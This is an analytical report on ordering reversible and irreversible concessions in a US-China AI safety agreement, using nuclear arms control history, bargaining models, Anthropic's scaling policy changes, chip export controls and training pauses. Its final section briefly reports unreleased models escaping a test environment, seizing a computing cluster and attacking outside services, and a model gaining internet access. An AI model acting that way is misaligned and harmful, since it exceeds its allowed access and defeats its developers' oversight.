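# Sequencing reversible and irreversible commitments in international AI safety agreements

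## What makes a commitment reversible

In an international AI safety agreement, states would limit the development of AI systems that they consider dangerous. Some of the steps a state can offer are easier to take back than others. A government that tells a company to suspend the training of a model can let the work resume the same day, but if it scraps a data centre, it has to build another to recover what it gave up. Diplomats discuss this difference as "irreversibility", and nearly all the practical experience with it comes from nuclear arms control.

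### The things an agreement would restrict

A training run is the process that produces an AI model. Thousands of AI chips, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic involved, work through an enormous body of text and other data for weeks or months and adjust billions of numbers called the model weights. For most purposes the weights are the model, because anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run it. The file can be copied like any other. Engineers save the weights at intervals during a run, so they can suspend it and later resume from the last saved copy with little lost work.

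Only a handful of factories can make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre also needs land, cooling equipment and as much electricity as a small city. The computing power that these chips and data centres supply is usually called compute.

A company that has trained a model can publish the weights for anyone to download, or it can keep them and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send requests to a model running on the company's machines. The company can close an API in minutes, but it cannot recall weights that others have already downloaded.

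Some of the vocabulary comes from arms control. Verification is how each side checks that the other is keeping the deal, through inspections, cameras, satellite images and exchanges of data. Breakout time is how long a party that breaks a deal needs to reach the forbidden capability. In the talks with Iran, for instance, American negotiators aimed for a breakout time of at least a year. Reversal time is how long a party needs to get back what it gave up, once it decides to. The two times can differ. Suppose a state dismantles its largest data centre, which would take two years to replace, but has hidden enough chips elsewhere to train the forbidden model in four months. Its reversal time is two years, but a rival should worry about its breakout time, which is only four months.

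Most proposals for an agreement focus on the United States and China. The companies with the most capable models are in those two countries, and so is most of the world's compute. If either stayed out, it could carry on alone, and the other would have little reason to hold back. Each government also treats the other's progress in AI as a security question, and Washington restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. Other states would eventually have to join, especially those that make the chips and chipmaking equipment. But the main problem resembles the one Washington and Moscow faced over nuclear weapons, because two rivals hold most of the capability. People who draft AI agreements borrow heavily from that history.

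### Four tests

A commitment is reversible if the party that made it can undo it quickly and cheaply, and irreversible if undoing it would take years or great expense. How easily a state can undo a commitment depends on the time and money required, whether the other side would see the reversal, and who has the power to carry it out. The last two factors also affect how much the other side can rely on the commitment.

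These tests often give different results. A laboratory that breaks a promise not to start a large training run may need little time and no new equipment, and outsiders may notice nothing. A company that reopens a closed API needs even less, but its customers know within the hour. Rebuilding a large data centre takes at least many months, costs billions of dollars, and is visible in satellite images once construction begins. Closing an API might therefore reassure a rival more than a promise about training would, even though it is very easy to undo, because the rival would find out at once if the API reopened.

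In *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025) count not only money but also equipment, time, and the risk of detection and punishment by other states as costs of rearming. They want the total cost to be too high for a government to seriously consider. Their study, for a Vienna research centre, also describes four criteria for irreversibility proposed in 2018 by the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, a group of states that studies how to check disarmament: the cost, difficulty and time of rebuilding a nuclear capability, and the likelihood that others would detect it.

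Those criteria cover time, cost and visibility. They leave out who controls the reversal, probably because in nuclear disarmament it seemed obvious that the state that gave up the bomb would be the one to rebuild it. With AI it is often less obvious. A state that has given up its chips may depend on a foreign supplier to replace them. A government that persuades a company to withdraw a published model cannot stop someone else from putting a copy back online. And the people who sign an agreement are seldom the only ones who can undo it, since a later president, a legislature or a company may also have that power.

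### Why irreversibility is a matter of degree

Critics and supporters of irreversible nuclear disarmament largely agree that it cannot be strictly irreversible. Ford (2024), a former American nonproliferation official and a critic of the whole idea, calls strict irreversibility "simply a fiction" in *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament*. Mayhew and colleagues, who support the idea, accept that a state prepared to bear the costs can always reconstitute a nuclear weapons capability.

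The reason is that knowledge remains after the weapons are dismantled. A nuclear capability, in their account, consists of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that explodes), delivery vehicles such as missiles, and the people and infrastructure behind them. A state can dilute the uranium, cut up the missiles and close the institutes, but it cannot remove what the institutes' staff know. Ford adds that a second attempt would be far easier than the first, because everyone now knows that such weapons are possible and many people understand at least the basics.

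The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear programmes, has faced a small version of this problem. Its rules let inspectors stop monitoring nuclear material once it is "practically irrecoverable". In the mid-1960s, member states argued that this judgement should depend on economics as well as technology, since recovery might be feasible but too expensive to be worthwhile. Mayhew and colleagues recount that later attempts to turn the phrase into technical criteria failed because nuclear waste comes in too many forms and concentrations.

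It makes more sense, then, to ask how irreversible a step is. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a spectrum that builds on a 2011 study by VERTIC, a British research group. At the most reversible end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps the components and everything else. At the other end of VERTIC's scale, it also gives up the means of production. Ritchie extends the scale to include giving up civil reactors and fuel plants, because a state with a nuclear power industry could rearm sooner than one without. He also borrows a distinction between "total" irreversibility, which no state can achieve, and "adequate" irreversibility, which makes going back harder but not necessarily impossible.

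That spectrum is awkward to apply to AI because many of the chips that could train a dangerous model also run ordinary commercial services. A state could move far along the spectrum only by giving up many uses of those chips that nobody objects to.

However, knowledge does not survive intact. Much of what weapons designers know is tacit knowledge that they learned by doing the work and that no manual contains. Ritchie uses American nuclear testing to show what happens to such knowledge. The United States carried out its last explosive test in 1992 but wanted to keep the ability to test. A 1993 directive required the Department of Energy to be able to test underground within 24 to 36 months of a decision to do so. Staff at the Nevada site held exercises and kept a list of retired specialists they could call back. In 2001 the Bush administration set out to cut the interval to 18 months.

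A 2021 report by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which Ritchie cites, nonetheless concluded that the country would struggle to meet its deadlines. The test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed". The Department of Energy had been more hopeful in 2017, when it planned on 6 to 10 months for a simple test with relaxed procedures, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one, and 60 months for a test to develop a new capability. Reversal time evidently depends on how much of the old capability a state wants back. Even so, over three decades and without anyone deciding that it should, a pause that officials had meant to keep reversible became much harder to reverse.

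An AI pause probably would not become harder to reverse in the way a nuclear test ban did. Nuclear testers had no other way to practise their skills. A pause on only the largest training runs would leave thousands of engineers doing nearly the same work on smaller models every day, so their skills would probably erode very little, though a long and broad halt might erode them. Much of the method is also in print.

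### Lost capability and changed intent

The testing case also shows that two different things can hinder a reversal. Ritchie distinguishes capacity, meaning the materials, expertise and infrastructure a state would need, from intent, meaning the political wish to go back. The United States lost much of its capacity to test even though its government wanted to keep that capacity. By contrast, Argentina and Brazil both kept a civil nuclear industry when they gave up their embryonic weapons programmes and set up a joint inspection agency. The main change there was political, as elected governments had replaced military ones in the 1980s.

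Ford draws on that case, and on South Africa, which dismantled a small arsenal as apartheid ended and the threat it had feared disappeared. He concludes that politics does more than clever treaty provisions to make disarmament last. The examples support him, but they are few, and none involves two great powers in open competition. Intent is also harder to base a deal on, because inspectors can count chips or missiles but can't verify what a government wants, and the next government may want something else. A state that distrusts its rival therefore has reason to ask it to give up capability, even if a real change of intent would be worth more.

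### How irreversibility became a principle

American and Russian negotiators took up the word "irreversibility" in the 1990s, when both countries were retiring many nuclear warheads and each wondered where the other's uranium and plutonium would go. In a January 1994 joint statement (Clinton administration, 1994), Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to set up a working group on the transparency and irreversibility of nuclear reductions. Its main purpose was to keep material from dismantled warheads out of new ones. That September the presidents told the group to pursue further measures by March 1995, according to the Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States (1994).

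In the *Joint Statement on the Transparency and Irreversibility* (1995, Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States), the American and Russian presidents declared that neither country would make weapons from surplus material out of eliminated warheads, from newly produced material or from civil stocks. To back these promises, they planned regular exchanges of data on stockpiles and mutual monitoring of the stores. This monitoring makes a reversal visible but barely changes reversal time, since the plutonium stays in its owner's hands.

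Two years later, the presidents set parameters for a future treaty, START III, that would have limited each side to between 2,000 and 2,500 strategic warheads by the end of 2007 (United States and Russia 1997). The parameters also called for destroying the warheads themselves, with the stated aim of promoting irreversibility. The two countries never concluded the treaty.

By then the idea was spreading beyond Washington and Moscow. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five recognised nuclear powers undertake to pursue disarmament and the other members forgo nuclear weapons. The members meet every five years or so to review progress. *Irreversibility in the context of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (2021), by Norway and the United Kingdom, points out that the treaty never mentions irreversibility. The principle first appeared in a text agreed by the members in the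 2000 NPT Review Conference's *Final Document* (2000), which lists 13 practical steps towards disarmament. Step five, a single line, calls for "the principle of irreversibility to apply to nuclear disarmament" and to related arms control and reductions, but gives no definition or procedure. Step ten is more concrete and calls for the nuclear powers to put surplus material under international verification to keep it permanently outside military programmes.

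The members reaffirmed the principle in 2010 and tied it to verification and transparency, but they still did not define it. Norway and the United Kingdom found that very few governments had reported in any detail on how they applied it. France was more specific than most, telling the 2015 conference that it was permanently dismantling its plants for weapons material at Marcoule and Pierrelatte, at a total cost of €6 billion. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without an agreed text. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the 2026 conference also deadlocked, this time over Iran. The 2010 wording is still the latest the members have agreed on.

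Ford stresses that the list containing step five also urged states to complete START II and START III and to strengthen the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, efforts that all later collapsed or lapsed. His deeper objection is that irreversibility is not always desirable. After the Cold War the United States took thousands of warheads out of service but kept some of them in storage as insurance. Without that reserve, he argues, it would have made its cuts more slowly and stopped sooner. This claim is counterfactual but plausible, and it implies that a state may give up more when it can take some of it back. He also suspects that the later decline of American weapons factories encouraged Russia and China to build up their arsenals, though he offers less support for this.

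Norway and the United Kingdom defend the principle of irreversibility but nearly agree with him on this point. They would apply it at the stages of disarmament where it is practicable and desirable, and use other standards elsewhere. Choosing those stages is hard because of the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it.

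## Why the order of concessions matters

The commitment problem arises because no court can make a powerful state keep an international agreement. Each party complies only while that serves its interests, and knows the same is true of the other. A party's potential gain from cheating at any moment depends on what it has already received and what it still has to give. Two deals with identical terms can therefore have different outcomes if their steps come in a different order.

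### An exchange in slices

Suppose A and B are rival states, and each wants the other to give up a group of large data centres. A state that gives them up loses 60 and its rival gains 100, so a completed exchange would leave each side 40 better off. Each side also gets a further benefit of 10, perhaps from trade, that lasts only while the deal holds. The numbers are made up, and only their relative sizes matter.

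If the two agree to dismantle everything on a single day, B can keep its data centres while A dismantles its own. B then saves 60 and loses only the 10. A can make the same calculation, so neither side dismantles anything.

Now suppose they dismantle the data centres in ten equal slices, one a month. With each slice, the giver loses 6 and the other side gains 10. A state that skips its turn saves 6, but its partner then stops too, so the cheater loses the continuing benefit of 10 and the net gain of 4 it would have made on every later slice. In the first month, it would lose 46. Even in the last month, with no slices left to come, it would lose 10 to save 6. Cheating always loses a state more than it saves, so the deal holds. This requires at least seven slices, because with six, skipping the last would save 10, exactly what the cheater would lose.

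### When only one side can go back

In the example so far, neither side can take back what it has given. Now suppose A still dismantles its data centres, but B only switches its own off. After the tenth slice, B switches everything back on. It regains 60 and loses 10, and A has nothing left to withhold. Thinner slices do not help, because a hundred of them would still add up to 60.

A can foresee that B will take everything back after the tenth slice, so A will not hand that slice over. Without a tenth slice to wait for, B does best to take everything back after the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier slice, down to the second. Only a deal that stops after one slice is safe, because B would then regain 6 but lose 10 by reneging. Libya and Ukraine both made an unequal exchange of this kind when they disarmed in return for promises.

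One repair is to raise the continuing benefit above 60, so that B loses more than it regains. Such benefits can grow as a relationship goes on. In Chisik's (1998) model of trade agreements, countries that specialise and invest in serving a particular partner have more to lose from a later break. Their cooperation starts slowly and deepens as those investments accumulate.

B could also give a hostage, meaning something it values and would forfeit if it broke the deal, such as money in an account that a third country controls. The hostage would have to be worth more than 50, since B loses the other 10 anyway. The holder must be willing to seize the hostage if B cheats and leave it alone if B complies, so the deal would partly depend on the holder keeping its own commitment.

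The most direct fix is to make B's concession as hard to undo as A's. If B also dismantles its data centres, the exchange in slices works again. B has no reason to rebuild if doing so would cost it more than 50, on top of losing the continuing benefit, so its step need not be strictly irreversible.

If A also only switches its data centres off, it can answer B's reversal with its own. B would regain 60 but lose the 100 that A's concession was worth, along with the 10. Taking back a little over half of its concession would be enough for A to deter B, provided that A noticed the reversal and reacted quickly. The exchange can therefore work when both sides can reverse their concessions or when neither can, but it is dangerous when only one can.

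### How far gradual steps can go

Lockwood and Thomas (2002), in *Gradualism and Irreversibility*, model two players who repeatedly choose how much to cooperate and can never lower their level of cooperation. Cooperating reduces a player's own payoff and raises the other's. In an ordinary repeated game, players can punish a cheater by cutting back their own cooperation, but here they can only withhold increases they had promised.

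The players therefore cannot begin with full cooperation, because they would have nothing left to withhold. They can't have a last step either, since nothing would deter a player from skipping it. (In the exchange between A and B, the continuing benefit of 10 protects the last slice, but Lockwood and Thomas's basic model has no such benefit.) Cooperation has to keep rising towards a limit it never reaches.

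How fast cooperation rises depends on patience, which economists measure with a discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. In the simplest version, where costs and benefits rise in proportion to cooperation, the players have completed a share 1 − aᵗ of full cooperation after t steps, where a is the cost of a concession divided by its value to the other side, and then divided by the discount factor. With the example's cost of 60 and value of 100, no continuing benefit, and a discount factor of 0.9, a is two-thirds. The players can safely begin with a third of the exchange, each later step is two-thirds the size of the one before, and after five steps they have completed about 87 per cent. If the discount factor is 0.6 or less, they cannot cooperate at all.

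When payoffs curve smoothly as cooperation increases, the highest level the players can approach is below full cooperation. In one of Lockwood and Thomas's examples, where full cooperation is 1 and the discount factor is 0.8, the players start at 0.4 and approach 0.8. Close to full cooperation, another joint step brings almost no net gain, but a player still gains appreciably by skipping its part. More patient players get closer to full cooperation but never reach it. For the same reason, rivals who take turns destroying weapons or chips might stop with some left.

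Lockwood and Thomas mention disarmament as an application, since complex weapons are hard to rebuild. They also find that letting players take back a small part of what they have given makes cheating more profitable but punishment more severe, and that the second effect is stronger. In the proportional version of the model, this holds at any degree of reversibility. Some ability to go back therefore helps cooperation in their model, but the players are identical, so the results don't cover a deal in which only one side can retreat.

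Gradualism has other causes too. Lockwood and Thomas point out that governments lower tariffs gradually even though they can raise them again at any time. Who moves first matters less than negotiators might suppose. In the proportional version, patient players who take turns do almost as well as players who move together.

### Concessions that shift the balance of power

In the exchange between A and B, a slice is worth the same whenever it changes hands. But a state that gives up weapons or computing power may be weaker in the next negotiation. Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996) studies two states that bargain repeatedly over territory. In each round, one state proposes a division, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The territory each state holds determines its chance of winning a war in the next round.

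If that chance changes smoothly with territory, the two states never fight. The state making the demands uses "salami tactics", taking slices just small enough that its rival would rather give way than fight. In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory, and each slice equals the cost of war to the state giving way, multiplied by the square of one minus the discount factor. Suppose war would cost that state the value of holding the entire territory for one round, and the discount factor is again 0.9. It then gives up 1 per cent of the territory in every round, so if it began with half, it disappears after 50 rounds. Had the territory made no difference to military power, the same state would have conceded 10 per cent at once and nothing afterwards. When territory affects future power, a state concedes more slowly but may never stop conceding.

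They do stop in some versions of the model. When extra territory improves a state's chances only a little, the two states settle on a roughly equal division, but when it improves them a lot, the larger state usually ends up with all or nearly all of the territory.

War can break out if a single concession would cause a sudden jump in one side's power. Fearon's examples are a river crossing and the Golan Heights, the high ground that Israel captured from Syria in 1967. If power is already somewhat out of balance, the state facing the demand may prefer fighting to conceding anything. Both states would gain if the one receiving the concession could promise not to use its new advantage, but such a promise would not be credible. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* adds that a state may offer its rival something less useful if the most useful concession would leave the state itself worse off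 later. For instance, a government might offer market access when its rival would rather it scrapped chips.

Dividing concessions into small steps protects both parties when they reciprocate, but it can ruin a state that makes all the concessions. To avoid this, an AI agreement would have to reduce both sides' capabilities roughly in step and avoid any single reduction that would leave one side unable to respond if the other cheated. Having each side give up the same number of chips may not be enough, because the loss can matter more to a state with fewer in reserve.

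### Costly steps as evidence of intent

A and B also knew what the other side wanted. Real governments often do not know whether a rival would be content with security or is waiting for a chance to exploit them. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can show they are trustworthy through costly signals, which are actions that a hostile state would be unwilling to imitate. This works if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Kydd applies the argument to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War.

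*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model. A benign state gains 2 if both sides cooperate and 1 if it exploits a partner that cooperates. A hostile state gains 1 from mutual cooperation and 2 from exploitation. Either type gets nothing if neither side cooperates and loses 1 if it cooperates alone. The payoffs follow the same pattern in both rounds, but the stakes can be smaller in the first.

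If the stakes in the opening round are very low, a hostile state will cooperate to win its partner's trust and exploit it later. If they are very high, a benign state will not take the risk unless it already trusts its partner. There is a range in between where only benign states cooperate, so cooperation proves good intent. This range is lower and narrower when the states trust each other less. With these payoffs, the opening round has to be worth between 40 and 67 per cent of the later one if each state sees one chance in five that the other is benign, and between 20 and 25 per cent if each sees one chance in ten.

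In principle, then, benign states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. Yoder and Haynes tested this by having people play the game in a laboratory. Moderate stakes reassured players best, as the model predicts. But the players cooperated much less often than they should have, and low initial trust reduced cooperation even when the stakes were right. Governments, unlike laboratory players, have intelligence services and years to study each other, but the result is still discouraging for two powers that begin with little trust.

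The model also suggests a drawback to starting with small steps. A first step worth a tenth of the deal limits what either side can lose, but a hostile state would willingly give up that much to reach the larger steps. Reversible steps are weak evidence too, because a state that switches off its data centres and can restart them next week has shown its rival little about its plans for next year. Destroying them is better evidence, because a hostile state would lose what it hoped to exploit. The shrinking steps in Lockwood and Thomas's model suggest a possible compromise, in which both sides begin with a substantial step and make the later ones smaller.

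### What inspectors learn

Inspection makes cheating easier to catch, but Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016) argue in *Trust or verification?* that agreeing to verification is itself an act of trust, because a state that lets inspectors in accepts that it will be more vulnerable. They study the INF Treaty of 1987, in which Washington and Moscow agreed to eliminate their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles.

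*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2020) uses this vulnerability to explain why states seldom agree to limit weapons, although doing so would save them a great deal of money. A deal is workable only if monitoring gives the other side a good enough chance of detecting a violation without giving it too large a military advantage. Inspectors who visit a base to confirm that it holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two sides go on arming. Coe and Vaynman first model a situation in which only one side might arm, and show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both might.

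This trade-off affects the order of steps because a government that expels inspectors cannot take back what they have learned. An inspector in an AI data centre might learn which equipment a saboteur should attack or, with enough access, copy the model weights. Granting inspection rights is therefore hard to undo, even when the pledge being verified is easy to undo. Two wary states could begin with methods that reveal little, such as satellite images and declarations of chip numbers, and allow closer access later.

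The kind of commitment also affects how much access inspectors need. They have to monitor working machines for as long as a pause on training lasts, but they can confirm that a particular data centre has been dismantled in a few visits, while learning much less about what it was doing. Neither method would reveal a data centre that the inspectors did not know about.

### Keeping options open or acting early

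Even a state that intends to keep its word may want a way out. Rodgers and Williams (2023), in *The Irreversibility Paradox*, argue that security concerns lead negotiators to favour flexibility over permanence. States want their rivals' concessions to last, but an irreversible agreement takes away their own ability to hedge against worsening relations. Most arms control treaties therefore let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, urged President Reagan to insist on such a clause in the INF Treaty because he feared the Soviet advantage in tanks.

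Rodgers and Williams conclude from six arms control arrangements that more flexible ones last longer, but their evidence is thin. By their own account, only one of the six, the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, still works relatively well, and the Soviet Union violated it from the start. The INF Treaty, which required physical destruction and intrusive inspections, worked very well for more than two decades. It also shows that an agreement can be easy to leave legally but hard to reverse physically, since either party could withdraw but would then have had to build new missiles. Negotiators who need an exit clause to win over a legislature can therefore include one without making the disarmament steps easy to undo.

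Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value." Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the classic argument for it in 1974, using the example of whether to develop wild land. If development is irreversible and its benefits are uncertain, a planner who expects to learn more should sometimes wait, even when developing now looks worthwhile on average.

Suppose a government is deciding whether to destroy a stock of chips. Destroying them has a value of 20 if advanced AI turns out to be very dangerous and −15 if it does not, and the two possibilities are equally likely. Destroying the chips now is therefore worth 2.5 on average. If the government instead pauses for a year and learns whether AI is very dangerous, it can keep the chips if it is not. Even if the delay reduces the benefit of destroying them from 20 to 18, waiting is worth 9 on average. Plan A, a proposal for a US-China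 agreement, includes an option-value argument about chips and software.

However, the calculation assumes that the government will be willing and able to act in a year. Waiting is worth less if a new leader or a diplomatic crisis might end the pause and prevent the destruction. With the numbers above, waiting is still better if the chance of being able to act later is above about 28 per cent. But if the government already thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI is very dangerous, acting now is worth 13 and waiting 14.4, so it should wait only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that it will be able to act later. People who disagree about when to take irreversible steps may do so because they disagree about how much they expect to learn and how long political will can last.

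Political will can be brief, and steps that are hard to undo often need it for longer because they are slow to carry out. After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced large cuts in shorter-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or verification. Rodgers and Williams stress how quickly the American side agreed on its part. The two countries also made a more formal agreement to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel, in a form that would be hard to use in weapons again. That agreement depended on plants that took years to build. The United States cancelled its own plant in 2016 after the costs rose sharply, and Russia suspended the agreement.

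Irreversible commitments can take longer to negotiate than reversible ones. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, treats cooperation as a bargain over terms followed by a period in which each side has to keep to them. States that care more about the future have a stronger reason to keep a deal, but also to hold out for better terms, because they will have to live with the result. Rivals who want to use a brief political opening could agree on a reversible halt first and negotiate permanent reductions while it is in force.

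Arrow and Fisher's planner also acted alone. In a deal between rivals, a capability that one state keeps as insurance looks to the other like a means of breaking out. In the original example, B keeps a way to reverse its concessions. Because A foresees that B might use it, A will risk only a single slice, and B gains 14 in total. If B had no way to reverse its concessions, the two could complete the exchange and B would gain 50.

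## Pledges, access limits, export controls and pauses

Nearly all the restraints that governments and companies have placed on AI resemble B's switched-off data centres, because whoever adopted them can drop them within days or weeks. The table applies the four tests of time, cost, visibility and control to the main kinds of restraint.

| Step | Time to reverse | Cost of reversing | Would a rival notice? | Who can reverse it |
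|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety pledge | As long as it takes to write a new policy | Some loss of reputation | Yes, if the company announces the change; perhaps not, if it quietly breaks the pledge | The company |
| Limit on API access | Minutes | None; reopening brings in revenue | Yes, if access is open to all; perhaps not, if it is for one customer | The company |
| Chip export control | Days to months | Little for the government | Yes, though weak enforcement is harder to see | The exporting government |
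| Training pause | Hours to days | Almost none | Perhaps not | The company, unless a law forbids it |
| Dialogue or incident channel | None | Some diplomatic embarrassment | Yes | Either government |

Some of these steps have effects that outlast them, and those effects can matter more in a negotiation than the steps themselves.

### Company pledges

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy listed levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording, which PC Gamer quotes, was a little softer. It said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training".

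In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. Version 3.0 of the policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also introduces a published list of safety plans. The company describes these as public goals rather than hard commitments, and promises to grade itself on them.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its capability levels had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. Firstpost reports that the company also cited "heightened competition".

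Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and that some now see no value in any laboratory's safety commitments. The timing partly supports them, because by its own account Anthropic rewrote the policy before its models reached the levels with the hardest requirements, so the promise lapsed just as it might have become difficult to keep. But a company that stops alone achieves little if its competitors continue. The episode is therefore stronger evidence against unilateral pledges than against pledges that rivals make to each other.

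The safeguards Anthropic had already built lasted better than its promises about later ones. It still uses the protections against chemical and biological misuse that it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish such frameworks. These laws let companies change their policies but make it harder to do so quietly. Changes can be frequent, and Anthropic had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* by July 2026. A treaty that relied on company policies would have to specify which version applied.

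### Access limits and distillation

Most of the best American models are available only through subscriptions or APIs, so their makers can refuse customers. Many leading Chinese companies publish their models' weights instead, so they cannot choose who uses them.

A customer with access to a strong model can improve a weaker one by distillation, which means sending the strong model a very large number of questions and training the weaker model on the answers. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had each documented large distillation campaigns. The campaigns that OpenAI and Google traced ran through networks of accounts that hid who was behind them. A company that bars a rival's laboratories from its API may therefore still be serving them.

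The dispute has since become diplomatic. In September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Beijing called the accusation "groundless".

If a company closes the accounts behind such a campaign, it prevents further copying, but the other side keeps the recorded answers and the model it trained on them. If that model's weights are public, neither party can control them. A short lapse in an access limit can therefore do lasting damage, while a cheater usually gains much less from a short lapse in a training pause because a large run takes weeks or months.

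Chan does not think distillation explains China's progress. He argues that it can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have published innovations of their own. The copied answers also lose value as better models appear. A rival permanently keeps what it gains through distillation, but those gains are a share of last year's capability and a poor guide to future capability.

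### Chip export controls

Export controls differ from the other steps because they restrain a rival instead of the state that adopts them. In a deal with China, the American concession would be to lift the controls.

In 2025 the US government tightened its controls on AI chip exports to China, then loosened them within months. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had made the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with the limits set in 2023. In April 2025 the government told the company it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In July the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it asked for 15 per cent of the revenue in return. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government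 received 25 per cent.

The United States and China spent the six months before Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing easing restrictions on each other, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Washington relaxed its rules on the H200 and some mid-range equipment, and China suspended its export controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, until November.

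American policy changed direction again on 16 November 2026, when the Commerce Department announced restrictions on chip exports to foreign data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing power to companies from China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Exporters will also need licences for Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen the same day.

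Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the meeting that the H200 is still the most advanced chip China can buy under licence (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The new rule followed a scandal that led to the departure of Nvidia's chief executive and drew attention to a Singapore company under investigation over chips diverted to China. In the Journal's reading, the scandal influenced the rule. If so, Beijing could learn little from the rule's timing about how Washington would respond to Chinese behaviour. Controls work poorly as a reward or punishment when they also change for domestic reasons.

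Lifting an export control is harder to undo than imposing one. A future US president could ban chip exports again within days, but could not recall chips already shipped unless they contained hardware locks. The US would keep some leverage over buyers that depend on foreign supply, because chips wear out and newer ones outperform them. Factories use up rare earths, so China gives away less lasting capability when it suspends its controls on them, unless buyers stockpile them.

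The United States could offer revocable access to computing power by letting Chinese companies rent chips in data centres in the United States. The operator could cut off a customer at once, although the customer would keep any model it had already trained. Current policy is moving away from this option, since the November rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips remotely.

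Imposing a control also has lasting effects, mainly because the other side adapts. According to Chan, American controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but have also pushed Beijing into a national effort to make its own chips. Nvidia held at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023; by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 per cent. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026. Bessent acknowledged a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China builds up its own industry, though he thinks that industry is many years behind. Chan also expects individual Chinese chips to remain inferior, but notes that Huawei compensates by linking large numbers of them together.

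The chip factories China has built in response to American export controls weaken those controls as leverage. China will keep the factories even if the United States lifts the controls, so access to American chips will be worth less to it than before. If American negotiators intend to trade the controls for Chinese restraint, they have a reason to do so early.

### Training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its own training twice in late summer 2026. In July, several of its unreleased models had broken out of a test environment, taken over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, the company suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. It also paused its largest frontier run, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20%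 compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. OpenAI describes it in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company now runs frontier training without a live internet connection and has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

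In both cases OpenAI decided what to stop and when to start again, and outsiders had to rely on its account. The pauses were tied to particular faults, so they had natural end points. But according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, many jobs remained suspended after the August pause until engineers had moved them to more secure systems. The monitoring introduced that month adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, so some of the slowdown continued after the pause.

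These episodes show that a leading company can halt its most valuable work for days or weeks and recover, but not that it would stop for a year because a rival had promised to do the same. Since a pause between states would not be for repairing a fault, negotiators would have to agree in advance on what would end it.

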